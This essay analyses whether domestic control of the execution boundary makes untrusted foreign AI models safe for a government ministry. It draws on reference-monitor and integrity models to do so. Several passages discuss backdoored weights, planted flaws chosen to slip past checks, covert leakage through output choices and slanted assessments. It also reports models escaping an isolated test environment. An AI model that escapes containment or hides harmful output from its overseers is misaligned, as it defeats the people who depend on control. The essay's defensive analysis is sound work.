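# Whether controlling the execution boundary makes untrusted foreign AI models safe to use

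## Foreign AI models in government and how such a system is built

Governments use large AI models for office work, for programming and increasingly for running their own computer networks. Few have a domestic company that builds the best models, so many consider a foreign model, which is one developed by an organisation under another state's jurisdiction. American and Chinese models are both foreign in Europe, and each is foreign in the other's country. The worry is that the developer's home state has power over the developer, and that the developer may have shaped the model in ways users cannot see. Some governments ban models from particular countries for this reason. Other governments and some engineers hold that a state can safely use a model it does not trust, provided domestic systems decide which of the model's proposals take effect.

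To test that view, suppose the foreign ministry of a mid-sized country has downloaded a foreign model and runs it on its own servers. The model proposes changes to the ministry's computer network, writes code for the system that handles visa applications, and drafts an assessment for the minister about a border dispute involving the model's home state. The ministry distrusts the developer but trusts its own engineers, who have made sure the model cannot change anything directly. Whether this keeps the ministry safe could easily differ from one job to the next.

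### What the ministry downloaded

A language model consists mostly of weights, the numerical parameters adjusted during training. Software on the ministry's servers converts a text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). It picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces all its output this way, whether a poem or a firewall rule.

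Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which about 104 billion are active at a time. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per parameter, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. Anyone may download them, but a single machine with a consumer graphics card almost certainly cannot run them. The ministry therefore needs a large server installation and a supplier for the chips.

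An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download and run on their own machines. The developer or another company runs a hosted model, and users reach it over a network. The same model can be both. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro over the internet on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). For those twelve days, a government could use the model only by sending its text to someone else's computers.

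*The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief for Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source AI, which also comes with the training data and code. Our ministry has only the weights. It can run, adjust and probe the model, but it has no record of what the developer trained it on.

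### One request, step by step

A network engineer at the ministry reports that embassy staff in a newly rented building cannot reach the visa database, and asks the system for a fix.

The engineer's request goes first to the harness, the software around a model that gives it prompts, memory, tools and credentials. The harness assembles one long text from standing instructions, her request, a description of the network and a list of tools the model may request. Ordinary use does not change the model's weights, so the harness must also save anything that matters from earlier sessions and add it to this text, which is why the model appears to remember them.

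The model returns more text, including a tool call, which is a structured request that names a tool and the values to use with it. Here the tool call is a request to read the firewall rules on the embassy's router, which determine what traffic the router lets through. The tool call is only text, so nothing happens to the router until another program acts on it.

In this ministry the other program belongs to the domestic control plane, the locally run systems that hold the credentials, rules, logs and execution gate, which admits or refuses each proposed action. Reading firewall rules is on the permitted list, so the gate admits the request. The control plane logs in to the router with a password that never appears in the model's input, fetches the firewall rules and passes them to the harness. The harness adds them to the prompt and runs the model again. When a model works in a loop like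 this, using each result to choose the next step, engineers call the whole arrangement an agent.

After about a dozen rounds, the agent proposes a firewall change that would let traffic from the new building's addresses reach the database. The ministry's rules classify any firewall change as sensitive, so the gate holds the proposal until a person, the approver, consents. The approver checks the addresses and agrees, and the control plane makes the change and records it. If the agent had proposed opening the database to the entire internet, a fixed rule could have rejected the proposal without anyone reading it.

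The gate sits at the execution boundary, the line between what a model outputs and what happens in a computer system or institution. Separating the harness from the control plane is a design choice. A simpler product might leave the passwords in the harness, and the harness might come from the same foreign company as the model, in which case very little at the boundary would be domestic.

For the visa code, the tool call submits a change to the program, and the same gate can block the change until automated tests pass and a human programmer approves it. Once the change is in, the code runs every day with the visa system's own permissions, and it keeps running after the ministry has switched the model off. For the border dispute, the output is a few pages of prose. The only tool call saves a draft in a folder, which there is no reason to block, and any effect the draft has comes when the minister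 reads it.

With a hosted model, the steps would be the same, but the system would send the assembled text, including the network description, out of the building to the hosting company on every round. That company could also alter the model or stop serving it.

### Why governments look abroad

The most direct reason is that most states cannot build a leading model themselves. Meinhardt and colleagues call full self-sufficiency in AI practically impossible. According to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a Carnegie Endowment and Stanford memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, countries are likely instead to secure access to foreign models and hardware, and to build some domestic capacity in case that access fails. That capacity may itself be a modified foreign open model. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended two of its strongest models for users in Europe and elsewhere on an order from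 the US Department of Commerce, as Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported. A model already stored on the ministry's own disks cannot be cut off this way.

The best open-weight models are only months behind the hosted models they would replace. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

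The most capable model a European ministry can run on its own servers is Chinese, and choosing an American one would put it roughly another three months behind. In October 2026, the French developer Mistral pitched its Large 4 model as the strongest open-weight system built outside China, which suggests that Chinese models were still stronger.

The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November), and Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag at four months since January 2026. The gap may also be wider on unfamiliar work. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from some time after January 2025, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public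 questions but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions, perhaps because developers tune their models, deliberately or not, towards tests they can see. A ministry's own network resembles the private tests more than the public ones, so I would treat three months as an optimistic estimate.

 

How much a lag of a few months matters depends on the job. The Carnegie and Stanford memo separates uses for which "good enough" AI will do from those that need frontier models, and observes that many countries have not settled in their national strategies which uses belong in each group. "Good enough" AI will probably do for visa software, but defending a network against attackers who have the newest models may require frontier models.

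The French state's digital directorate, DINUM, runs a platform called Albert API, through which ministries can connect their own programs to a choice of AI models. *Le « prompt power » chinois, épisode 2* (Mendès France, 2026) cites official figures of more than 70 public projects and more than 100,000 requests a week. In October 2026 the choice included two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek V4 Flash, the latter on trial from 26 July to 31 October. In the platform's model list, DINUM warns that DeepSeek's answers may show some forms of censorship and recommends the model only for generating code.

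In early June 2026, the French Treasury gave about a hundred staff an assistant that ran on a Qwen model. Several of them reported slanted answers on China-related subjects, and the Treasury stopped the trial on 23 June and switched to a Mistral model the next day, according to Clubic's *IA chinoise : Bercy stoppe un test après des réponses jugées biaisées* (2026).

### The European Union's tests

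The EU's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the European Commission's science service (the Joint Research Centre) have begun testing Chinese open-weight models. Officials confirmed the tests to Politico in October 2026, according to *EU’s cyber agency and research centre are testing Chinese AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The Joint Research Centre's work is part of a wider study that also covers leading American and European systems. A Commission spokesperson said the study aims to find out what the models can do, where they fall short and what risks they carry. The centre runs the models on its own secure computers and has not asked the Chinese developers for special access or licences. This is close to the ministry's position, but unlike the ministry, the Commission does not plan to use the models in its daily work, so no decision depends on their output. A second official said that safety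 and security were not the main focus of the tests. A good result would therefore give the ministry better evidence that the model is useful than that it is safe to rely on.

ENISA's tests cover a couple of Chinese open-weight models. The agency already has access to advanced models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so it can compare them. The two bodies are also building a shared platform, due by the end of 2026, where sectors such as energy, finance and health can try AI tools on mock networks. For the ministry's network job, the platform may be more useful than the tests, since an agent that breaks a mock network does no harm.

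### What "sovereign" AI products contain

If a ministry uneasy about this bought a product marketed as "sovereign AI" instead, it would probably still be buying foreign components. Meinhardt and colleagues surveyed such products from five large American companies and smaller firms around the world, and found that most are built on foreign technology.

By June 2026 Nvidia, the American chip designer, had led or supported the building of ready-made AI data centres, which it calls AI factories, in 25 countries. OpenAI offers governments local access to its models and some adaptation to local needs, but the customer cannot inspect or modify the underlying system. The cloud companies sell several degrees of separation. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud. In France, the defence group Thales holds the majority of S3NS, which operates a cloud on Google's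 technology under French control. The most isolated installations have no connection to the supplier's global network, and security-cleared local staff manage them.

The smaller firms are less independent than their marketing implies. Every one that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed had notable foreign dependencies, whether on Nvidia's designs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Microsoft's cloud or another country's language models. Sovereign Australia AI, which plans an Australian model for Australian users, relies on Nvidia chips. Companies that adapt models to a local language mostly start from American open-weight models. Sellers use "sovereign" to refer more to where a system runs, and under whose law, than to who made its parts.

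The survey was selective, and its authors caution against sweeping conclusions. Stanford's institute has also taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and one of the authors is a consultant to Google. These ties are a reason for some caution about the brief's advice that governments accept certain dependencies on American suppliers. They are less of a reason to doubt the finding that these companies' products leave their customers dependent, because that finding is unfavorable to the donors.

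Chinese models have entered the same market. LeMagIT's *IA : « Les modèles chinois s’affirment comme des alternatives »* (2026) reported in September that they had won over even French suppliers that present themselves as sovereign. Mendès France's *Europe, we have a problem* (2026) pointed out that Mistral, whose model replaced Qwen at the French Treasury, also offers its customers GLM, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A ministry that buys from a European supplier still has to ask which model it is getting.

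## The claim that control over execution is enough

If the ministry cannot avoid foreign models, it can try to make their origin matter less. It could assume the weights have been tampered with and rely on its own control plane for safety. It would then not need to find out whether the developer had tampered with them, which would help a buyer that has only the weights to examine.

### The argument in four premises

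Set out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every effect on the state's systems passes through the execution gate.
2. The state holds the gate domestically, and the model cannot alter it.
3. The gate can tell acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones.
4. The model can do harm only through effects that pass the gate.

Therefore the state need not trust the model.

"Need not trust" could mean that the model is safe to use or, more weakly, that the model can do no more harm than the gate lets through. A bank whose payment system refuses transfers above €1,000 limits how much a dishonest clerk can steal in one transfer. The clerk is still not safe to employ, because he or she can make small fraudulent transfers or give customers bad advice, which doesn't go through the payment system.

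Premises 1 and 2 establish most of the weak conclusion. If every effect passes through the gate, and the gate works as the ministry configured it, the model cannot make a firewall change that the gate would refuse. This limits only the harm done through the ministry's systems. Extending the limit to all harm also requires premise 4, which rules out other routes, such as a misleading memo.

The strong conclusion also needs premise 3, because the gate provides safety only if it blocks harmful proposals. Premise 3 is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the gate has to check combinations of proposals as well as single ones. For example, two changes to a network can each be harmless alone but expose a database together.

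The weak conclusion is still useful. If the gate lets the model read firewall rules and do nothing else, the ministry knows in advance roughly the worst that can happen to its firewalls, however capable or hostile the model is, without having to understand its weights. But the limit may also be of little use, since a gate that allows everything satisfies premises 1 and 2 too.

### The reference monitor

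The thinking behind premises 1 and 2 goes back at least to *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), which reported the work of a panel that included experts from the National Security Agency. The study was for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Many of these users would write and run their own programs. The panel worried mainly about a "malicious user", someone with legitimate access who writes a program to seize control of the operating system. It proposed checking what each program tried to reach while running, whatever its author intended.

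The panel called this check a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use some data, another program or a device, the monitor compares the attempt with a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and entries such as "read" or "write" in the cells. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) credits the concept to earlier work by Lampson, Graham and Denning, among others.

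A working monitor has to meet three requirements:

- **It is always invoked.** If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus themselves, and somebody has to verify them to the same standard.
- **It is tamper-proof.** A program that can alter the monitor can give itself any permission it likes.
- **It is small enough to analyse and test completely.** Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

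Anderson showed how a real operating system, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but when the operating system did a job for the user, such as reading a file, it mostly ran with that restriction suspended. The operating system itself didn't qualify as the monitor either, because it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had already broken into it several times.

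This closely matches the modern argument. "Always invoked" restates premise 1, and "tamper-proof" is the part of premise 2 about the model altering the gate. The domestic part of premise 2 has a precedent too. Anderson warned that the Air Force cannot rule out a hidden "trap door" in software that the manufacturer maintains, and therefore wanted security-cleared people to write the security functions in a secure environment. The size requirement matches no premise, but it gives the ministry a way to check that premises 1 and 2 are true.

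This understandably appeals to a government that distrusts its supplier. The panel concentrated trust in a small piece of software written by vetted people, so that the Air Force could worry less about the rest. The domestic control plane is meant to do the same, with the foreign model in place of the suspect program.

None of the three requirements concerns premise 3. Anderson described the mechanism as a device for containing running programs and left the decision about who may use what to a separate authorisation mechanism. For the Air Force, much of that decision had already been made, because documents had classifications and people had clearances, so the monitor could look up the answer. Proposed firewall changes are not already classified as wise or unwise, so the ministry's gate has to work that out each time.

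Monitors built for AI agents have the same gap. In *Agenra*, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) present a monitor with a mathematically verified core, but acknowledge that it cannot enforce a rule missing from its policy or check whether a human reviewer judged correctly. According to *Kairos* (2026), whether an action is authorised often depends on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A gate that can only allow or refuse an action will therefore err towards blocking legitimate work or letting attacks through.

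Premise 3 is also hard to reconcile with the requirement that the monitor be small. A rule that rejects any firewall change open to the whole internet takes a few lines, and an engineer can test it thoroughly. Judging whether 500 lines of visa code contain a hidden flaw would take a large program, another AI model or a person, and nobody can verify any of those completely. The ministry can keep the gate small by having it check only that the approver has consented. Premise 3 then depends on how good the approver is, and establishing that requires a different kind of evidence, about people.

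Premise 4 is even further from the 1972 design. A reference monitor controls whether a program may write to a file, but it does not check whether what the program writes is true. Anderson listed problems that the principles do not cover, including user identification, physical security, communications and faulty hardware. The list does not include an authorised reader believing a false report.

### Who holds the view, and how firmly

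*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a "sovereign AI cloud" in which an external model may propose actions but only a local broker with domestic credentials can carry them out. He and Yu accept that false evidence signed by an authorised source remains a risk, and they do not claim that their design makes the model correct or aligned. Their conclusion is therefore a version of the weak one.

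*Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) considers whether the final say should belong to the developer, who usually knows the model's dangers best, or to the organisation that deploys the model and bears the consequences. Wang would let developers decide whether to release a dangerous model, but would give the deploying organisation final authority over particular actions, because the deciding facts are mostly local. When an agent changes a live system, the developer sees a command, whereas the organisation knows what depends on that system, whether it can undo the change and who has to approve it.

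Wang also compares public guidance from the EU, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada. All five assign responsibilities to organisations that use AI, although the EU's rules put the most emphasis on developers' obligations.

This is a good argument for keeping the gate at home, and it gives some support to premise 3, since the ministry knows better than any developer which addresses belong to its embassy. It is much weaker against hidden behaviour. Wang answers the objection that developers may know of failures deployers cannot see by saying that developers should disclose more. That is reasonable when the developer is honest, but our ministry worries that the developer may be hiding something.

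Developers are also disclosing less, according to the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wang cites. Its average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Wang treats the fall as a reason not to give developers more authority, but it is equally a reason to think that deployers know less about the models they are governing. Wang works for Ond Holdings and acknowledges that the paper's closeness to the governance system it favours could bias the comparison.

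Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, treat containment as one of several things a state needs. They recommend narrow credentials, separated networks, permissions the state can revoke, and enough monitoring to notice a runaway process. They conclude that dependent states most need the capacity to "evaluate, contain and operate whatever models they can obtain". They list evaluation first, so they presumably would not rely on containment alone.

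Woodward and Rogoyski think that any organisation can practise containment on its own infrastructure without owning a leading model. This may be optimistic. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment it believed was isolated and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who set up the test more than the models, which seems fair. But a ministry would also be relying on people, probably with less experience of AI than OpenAI's staff, and they would have to keep premise 1 true every day.

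The US government has adopted part of the same approach for its own agencies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 directs the national-security agencies to use commercial and open-source models from a range of companies while keeping control of how the agencies' critical systems operate. This requirement does not imply that control makes any supplier's model safe.

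Some American companies go further. In July 2026 the Little Tech Association wrote to the government on behalf of 179 founders and member companies, in a letter that Woodward and Rogoyski discuss. The association accepted that models controlled by an organisation in an adversary's jurisdiction might warrant stricter requirements in government systems. But it said publicly available weights hosted domestically should not face them unless there was continuing foreign control, remote access or exposure of data.

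By that standard, the ministry's downloaded model would probably not face the stricter requirements, even without a gate. Much depends on what counts as continuing foreign control. A backdoor in the weights could preserve some of the developer's influence without any connection to the developer, and a rule based on hosting and access might not cover it.

Opposition to bans can also rest on other grounds. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* argues against banning Chinese models partly because people who want restrictions offer little or no evidence of the security threats they cite. This is independent of the execution argument, which is supposed to work even if the model is hostile. A lack of evidence of hostility therefore does not support the execution argument, and the discovery of a backdoor would not by itself refute it.

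### Data residency, hardware and national models

Governments pursue several other policies under the heading of sovereignty, and people can easily credit one with the benefits of another. Data residency, for example, keeps data within the country. A ministry could comply fully and still give the agent its router passwords, which would leave no gate between the agent and the routers.

A domestic gate can also stand between the ministry's network and a hosted foreign model, and decide which of the model's proposals take effect. But the hosting company receives a description of the network with each request. If the company misuses that description, the harm does not come through any proposal the gate admitted, so premise 4 fails for hosted models wherever secrecy matters.

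Owning the machines is not enough either. *DICOMPUTE* (2026) points out that a locally hosted model may still depend on a foreign service for authentication, downloads or management, or may send usage data abroad. The paper recommends an inventory of such dependencies, covering signing keys, administrative access, backup locations and the ability to work offline. Suppose the ministry's gate had to contact a foreign identity service before accepting an approver's login. Premise 2 would then be false even if the ministry owned every computer in the building.

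Training a national model is a more direct remedy because it replaces the distrusted developer, but most states cannot afford it. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a trend that puts the cost of a single training run for a large leading model above a billion dollars by 2027. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for running existing models costs tens to low hundreds of millions, and that adapting an open-weight model to a national language costs less than ten million.

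That last option is cheap because someone else has already paid for the original training. If the original developer was foreign, the "national" model is built on foreign weights and raises the same question of trust. A model trained at home from scratch would avoid this problem, but it could still make mistakes, so the ministry would want a gate anyway.

### The ministry's three jobs

The argument works best for the network. The control plane holds the passwords, so premises 1 and 2 are plausible as long as the engineers have left no other path to the routers, which they can test. Premise 3 is also plausible for many changes, because a proposed firewall rule is short and has a fixed form. It specifies which addresses may reach which service, and the approver can compare those addresses with the ministry's own records for the new building.

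If a monitoring system wrongly reports a fault, both the model and the approver may still see good reason for an unnecessary change. And if the ministry comes to rely on the agent to notice intrusions, the agent can do harm by failing to report one. No proposal reaches the gate in that case, so premise 4 does not quite hold even here. The ministry could reduce this problem by keeping an alarm system that does not use the model.

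The gate checks each change to the visa software once and does not review what the code does afterwards. Premise 1 is therefore true only in the sense that all the code's later effects pass through the gate together, when the change is approved. Premise 3 then requires the tests and the human programmer to establish in advance how the code will handle every application it will ever receive.

Anderson's panel recognized this problem in 1972. It worried that an application could contain a trap door that stayed inactive until a collaborating user typed a particular string of characters. In visa software, that string could be an unusual entry on an application form, and the software would pass tests that did not include it.

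A reference monitor can still help once the code is running. The ministry could let the visa program reach only the visa database, so that a hidden flaw in the program could not affect the diplomatic archive. But the visa program must be able to approve visas to do its job, so this limit would not stop it from approving the wrong ones.

For the border assessment, premises 1 and 2 hold almost trivially, since the model can only save a draft in a folder. Premise 3 also holds if the gate only has to judge the act of saving, because saving a draft is harmless. But premise 4 fails. The draft can leave out a treaty or overstate the other side's military strength, and the minister may then give up a claim that the country could have defended. The French Treasury stopped its trial of a Qwen assistant because of slanted answers, which an execution gate would not have corrected.

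The ministry could extend the gate to cover the content as well, but it would then need someone who knew enough about the dispute to spot what was missing, and that person could perhaps have written the assessment. A defender of the argument might reply that the minister is the real gate, since nothing happens in the dispute until the minister decides. But premise 2 would then be doubtful, because the assessment informs the minister's judgement, and a model that can slant the assessment can alter the gate.

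## What a boundary guarantees about secrecy, integrity and availability

The ministry's gate limits what the model can do through the ministry's own systems. How useful that limit is depends on what the ministry wants to protect. Security engineers usually separate three goals: secrecy (information does not leak), integrity (nobody corrupts data or decisions) and availability (the service keeps working).

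Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives a rough idea of how well a gate can protect secrecy, integrity and availability. It considers a mechanism that can only watch a program run and stop it before a forbidden step. Such a mechanism can enforce a rule that something must never happen, such as "no firewall rule may open the database to the internet". It cannot enforce a rule that something must eventually happen, since stopping a program does not make it do its job. It also cannot tell from a single run whether an output reveals a secret, because that depends on what the program would have produced if the secret had been different. A gate can still protect secrecy with a stricter rule, such as blocking everything that might reach an outsider.

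The execution gate is a mechanism of this kind, so it is best suited to protecting integrity, at least where the ministry can write down what must never happen. Secrecy depends more on where the model runs than on the gate, and availability hardly depends on the gate.

### Secrecy on the ministry's own servers

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson, one of the researchers behind the reference monitor, described a problem very close to the ministry's. A customer gives private data to a program that somebody else wrote and owns. Even if the operating system keeps the program away from the customer's other files, the program may not do what its owner advertised, or it may pass the data to its owner. Lampson used the term "confinement" for preventing such leaks. He observed that a program leaks nothing if it cannot call other programs and keeps no data from one use to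 the next, but few useful programs can work under such isolation.

Running a language model involves only arithmetic on the prompt and the weights, which opens no network connection and leaves the weights unchanged. Matsuoka (2026) therefore concludes in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send data out by itself, even if its weights encode malicious behaviour.

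This is probably the strongest guarantee a boundary offers, because it holds even if no one understands the model's weights. The ministry's engineers can confirm it by inspecting cables and network settings, which they already know how to do.

The guarantee covers a model's weights but not everything that arrives with them. Matsuoka lists malware in a model's package or loading code as a separate danger from a backdoor in the weights. Such malware is ordinary software and could open a connection if the machine had network access. The ministry can reduce this risk by restricting model files to formats that hold only numbers and by writing or vetting the loading code itself. The harness also needs attention because it stores the agent's memory. If the visa office and the minister's staff share a harness, the model could reveal the staff's information to the visa office without any data leaving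 the building.

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, working at the MITRE Corporation for the US Air Force from 1973, developed a rule that deals with this sort of mixing. It gives every file and running program a level, such as public, restricted or secret. A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's, and may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's. Information therefore cannot move to a lower level, even if the program is hostile and the person running it doesn't know.

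To apply the rule, the ministry would classify the model at the level of the most secret item in its prompt or memory, and treat everything it produces as equally secret. Because the weights do not change in use, the ministry can run one copy for public material and another for secret material, each with a separate memory. But if the ministry trains a copy further on secret cables, the new weights become secret too, and the ministry cannot share them with departments that lack the clearance.

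The rule would also stop useful work if followed strictly. A network agent that had read secret cables could not change a router in a rented embassy building, because the router has a lower secrecy level than the cables. Bell and LaPadula therefore exempted certain trusted programs from the writing rule. In the ministry, the exception would be the approver, who would have to judge whether a proposed change would reveal secret information.

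Some outputs must reach outsiders. Lampson's example was the bill for a program's services, which the program's owner must be able to see. For the ministry, it might be a letter to a visa applicant or a page on the public website. Information theory limits how much such outputs can reveal. If the gate allows *n* possible outputs, the choice among them can carry at most log₂(*n*) bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question.

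If the model picks one of 16 standard letters for each applicant, each choice carries at most log₂(16) = 4 bits. A thousand letters then carry at most 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes, which is about 80 words of plain text. Free text can carry far more. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token could carry up to 16.6 bits, so a page of 500 tokens could carry up to about a thousand bytes. The real figure must be lower, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish that a human reader would notice. Only outputs that an outsider can observe count toward these totals.

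A domestic boundary therefore protects large secrets much better than small ones. Leaking the diplomatic archive through the choice among standard letters would take impractically long. But the minister's minimum terms in the border dispute might fit in only a few bits. For secrets that short, the ministry should rely less on the gate and more on keeping them out of the prompt, as it already does with the router passwords.

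### Secrecy when the model runs abroad

With a hosted model, the prompt has to leave the country before the model can propose anything. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the host normally has to decrypt it to run the model. Matsuoka notes that a hosting company can keep customers' prompts without a sophisticated backdoor. Some processors can keep data encrypted even from the company operating them, but the ministry would have to trust the chip's designer and the host's set-up instead.

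A provider may keep users' prompts as a matter of openly stated policy. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company required customers of its Claude Fable 5 model to accept 30-day retention of their data so that it could study and stop jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. That is a reasonable motive, and Anthropic acknowledged that the policy had real drawbacks with customers. But a foreign ministry using the model would still have a month of its prompts stored on someone else's computers, under another state's law.

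China's government has raised a similar concern about American models. Anthropic and OpenAI do not officially serve users in mainland China, so many developers there reach Claude and GPT through relay services, which pass requests to several companies' models through one interface. *China warns of security risks in relay services for foreign AI models* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the Ministry of State Security warned about these services on 8 June 2026. The ministry said some operators lacked proper qualifications and kept user data on their servers without adequate encryption, so sensitive information could leak or be sold. It also raised concerns about unauthorised cross-border data transfers and advised developers to choose authorised platforms.

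The warning was more about relays than about the American developers. A relay adds a second company that can read everything, and the user often knows less about that company than about the developer. A European office that reaches a Chinese model through a cheap reseller could face the same risk. Using an authorised relay would guard against a careless middleman, but the foreign host would still receive the prompt.

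In Bell and LaPadula's terms, sending a prompt to the host counts as writing to a less trusted place. Their rule would allow the ministry to send only material it is content for the host, and perhaps the host's government, to read. Enforcing this requires a check on what goes out, separate from the execution gate's check on what comes back.

Such a check might let the visa code through if the ministry planned to publish it anyway. It could replace the network's names and addresses with placeholders, but the agent would still need to know how the machines connect, which is much of what an intruder would want to know. The border assessment is the hardest to disguise because the question alone reveals which dispute the minister is worried about and when.

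### Integrity: untrusted data and the check

Lampson also worried that the program might not do what its owner advertised. Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, addressed this in *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) by reversing Bell and LaPadula's rule. Biba's levels measure reliability rather than secrecy. In the strict version, a program may not read data less reliable than itself or write to anything more reliable. In a milder version, the program may read anything, but its level drops to that of any less reliable data it reads.

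If the ministry gives the foreign model a low integrity level and its own routers a high one, Biba's strict version forbids the network job. The milder version matters more for the border dispute, if we extend Biba's rules from computers to the minister. A minister who reads the model's draft then drops to the draft's integrity level, and so does every decision that follows from the draft.

Neither version provides a way for unreliable data to become reliable, which is what the ministry needs. David Clark and David Wilson addressed this problem in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that businesses care more about fraud and error than about disclosure, and that accountants had long had methods for dealing with both. For example, a company receives invoices from outside and pays each one only after somebody has matched it with an order and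 a delivery.

Clark and Wilson called data that the system must keep correct "constrained", and data from outside "unconstrained". Only approved procedures may change constrained data. A procedure that takes in unconstrained data must either turn each possible value into valid constrained data or reject it. The foreign model's proposals are unconstrained data, the router's settings are constrained data, and the gate is the procedure between them.

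A computer can enforce some of Clark and Wilson's rules, such as who may run which procedure on which data. People have to certify the others, including the rule that a procedure handles every input correctly, and they have to do so again for each application. Premises 1 and 2 of the execution argument belong with the enforceable rules, while premise 3, that the gate can tell acceptable proposals from unacceptable ones, needs certification. Clark and Wilson also barred anyone who certifies a procedure from running it, so the ministry should not let the engineer who writes the gate's rules also be the approver.

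The words "every possible value" matter a great deal when the supplier may be hostile. Suppose the model makes 10,000 proposals a year, 1 per cent of them harmful, and the ministry has measured that its check catches 90 per cent of harmful proposals. On average, the check would stop 90 of the 100 harmful proposals and miss ten. This estimate is useful if the harmful proposals are accidental. But if the developer planted them, it could have chosen the kind that such checks usually miss, and all 100 might get through, even though the ministry correctly measured how well its check catches accidental ones.

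### How cheaply an output can be checked

The integrity guarantee can therefore be no better than the check on the model's output, and some kinds of output are much harder to check well than others.

A machine-checked proof takes the least work to verify. The model writes a mathematical proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a small program confirms that each step follows from the ones before. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, so a hostile model can waste the ministry's time but cannot get a false theorem accepted, provided the checking program is sound. People still have to read the theorem to see whether it covers what they need, because a proof that the visa software never approves an application without a passport number does not show that the software rejects invented numbers.

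The next case is a configuration change with fixed limits. The gate might let the agent open one of five named services to addresses in the ministry's register of buildings, on one of 40 routers, and nothing else. It can check every field against a list, and the engineers can review every change it could admit and decide whether each is acceptable. To catch harmful combinations, the gate should also compute and test the configuration that each change would produce. Clark and Wilson proposed a similar check, a procedure that periodically confirms that all the constrained data is in a valid state. These checks limit the harm a change can do, but they do not establish that the change is wise.

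A large body of code is much harder to check. Tests cover only some inputs, and even a form with 30 yes-or-no questions has more than a billion possible combinations of answers. Automated tools find many known kinds of flaw, but Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no program can decide for every other program whether it behaves as intended. Human review is expensive, and a deliberate flaw may look like an ordinary mistake. These limits matter in practice because testers have caught released models writing insecure code.

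The political assessment takes the most work to check and remains the least certain afterwards. A junior official can confirm its dates and quotations in an afternoon. But an assessment can mislead even if all its facts are correct, and only someone who could have written it is likely to notice what it left out. Many of its claims are about what another government intends, which no register records. Even the outcome of the dispute may not show whether the assessment was right, because the minister will never see what would have happened on different advice.

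The ministry has some control over where its outputs fall in this order. It can replace free-form router commands with a template. It can ask for visa code that comes with a proof of its most important properties, and the foreign model can write that proof, since it doesn't matter who does. For the border dispute, it could ask the model only for a list of treaties and incidents with references, and leave the assessment to its own diplomats. False entries would then be easy to find, but a missing treaty would be no easier to notice.

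Checking the model's answers takes the same effort when the model is hosted abroad, but the ministry's past experience with the model becomes less informative. If the ministry runs the model on its own servers, it can compute a fingerprint of the weights file and confirm that the model is the one it tested last month. A hosting company can change the model between requests or serve different versions to different customers, who see only the answers.

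A documented change of this kind followed the US government's objections to Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. When it blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic announced all this, and nothing suggests it was aimed at foreign customers. But the service called "Fable 5" on 1 July differed from the one on 12 June, so a ministry that had tested it in the first week would have had to test it again.

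### Availability, and what a gate cannot supply

A gate can refuse an action but cannot make one happen, so the domestic control plane can do little for availability beyond stopping the model from making things worse. It can, for example, block a proposal to delete the visa database. It also has to protect the means of recovery. Matsuoka describes a scenario in which an agent's credentials give it access to the backups as well as the live systems, so restoring from backup either fails or brings back the fault that caused the damage. The ministry should keep backups out of reach of any tool the model can request.

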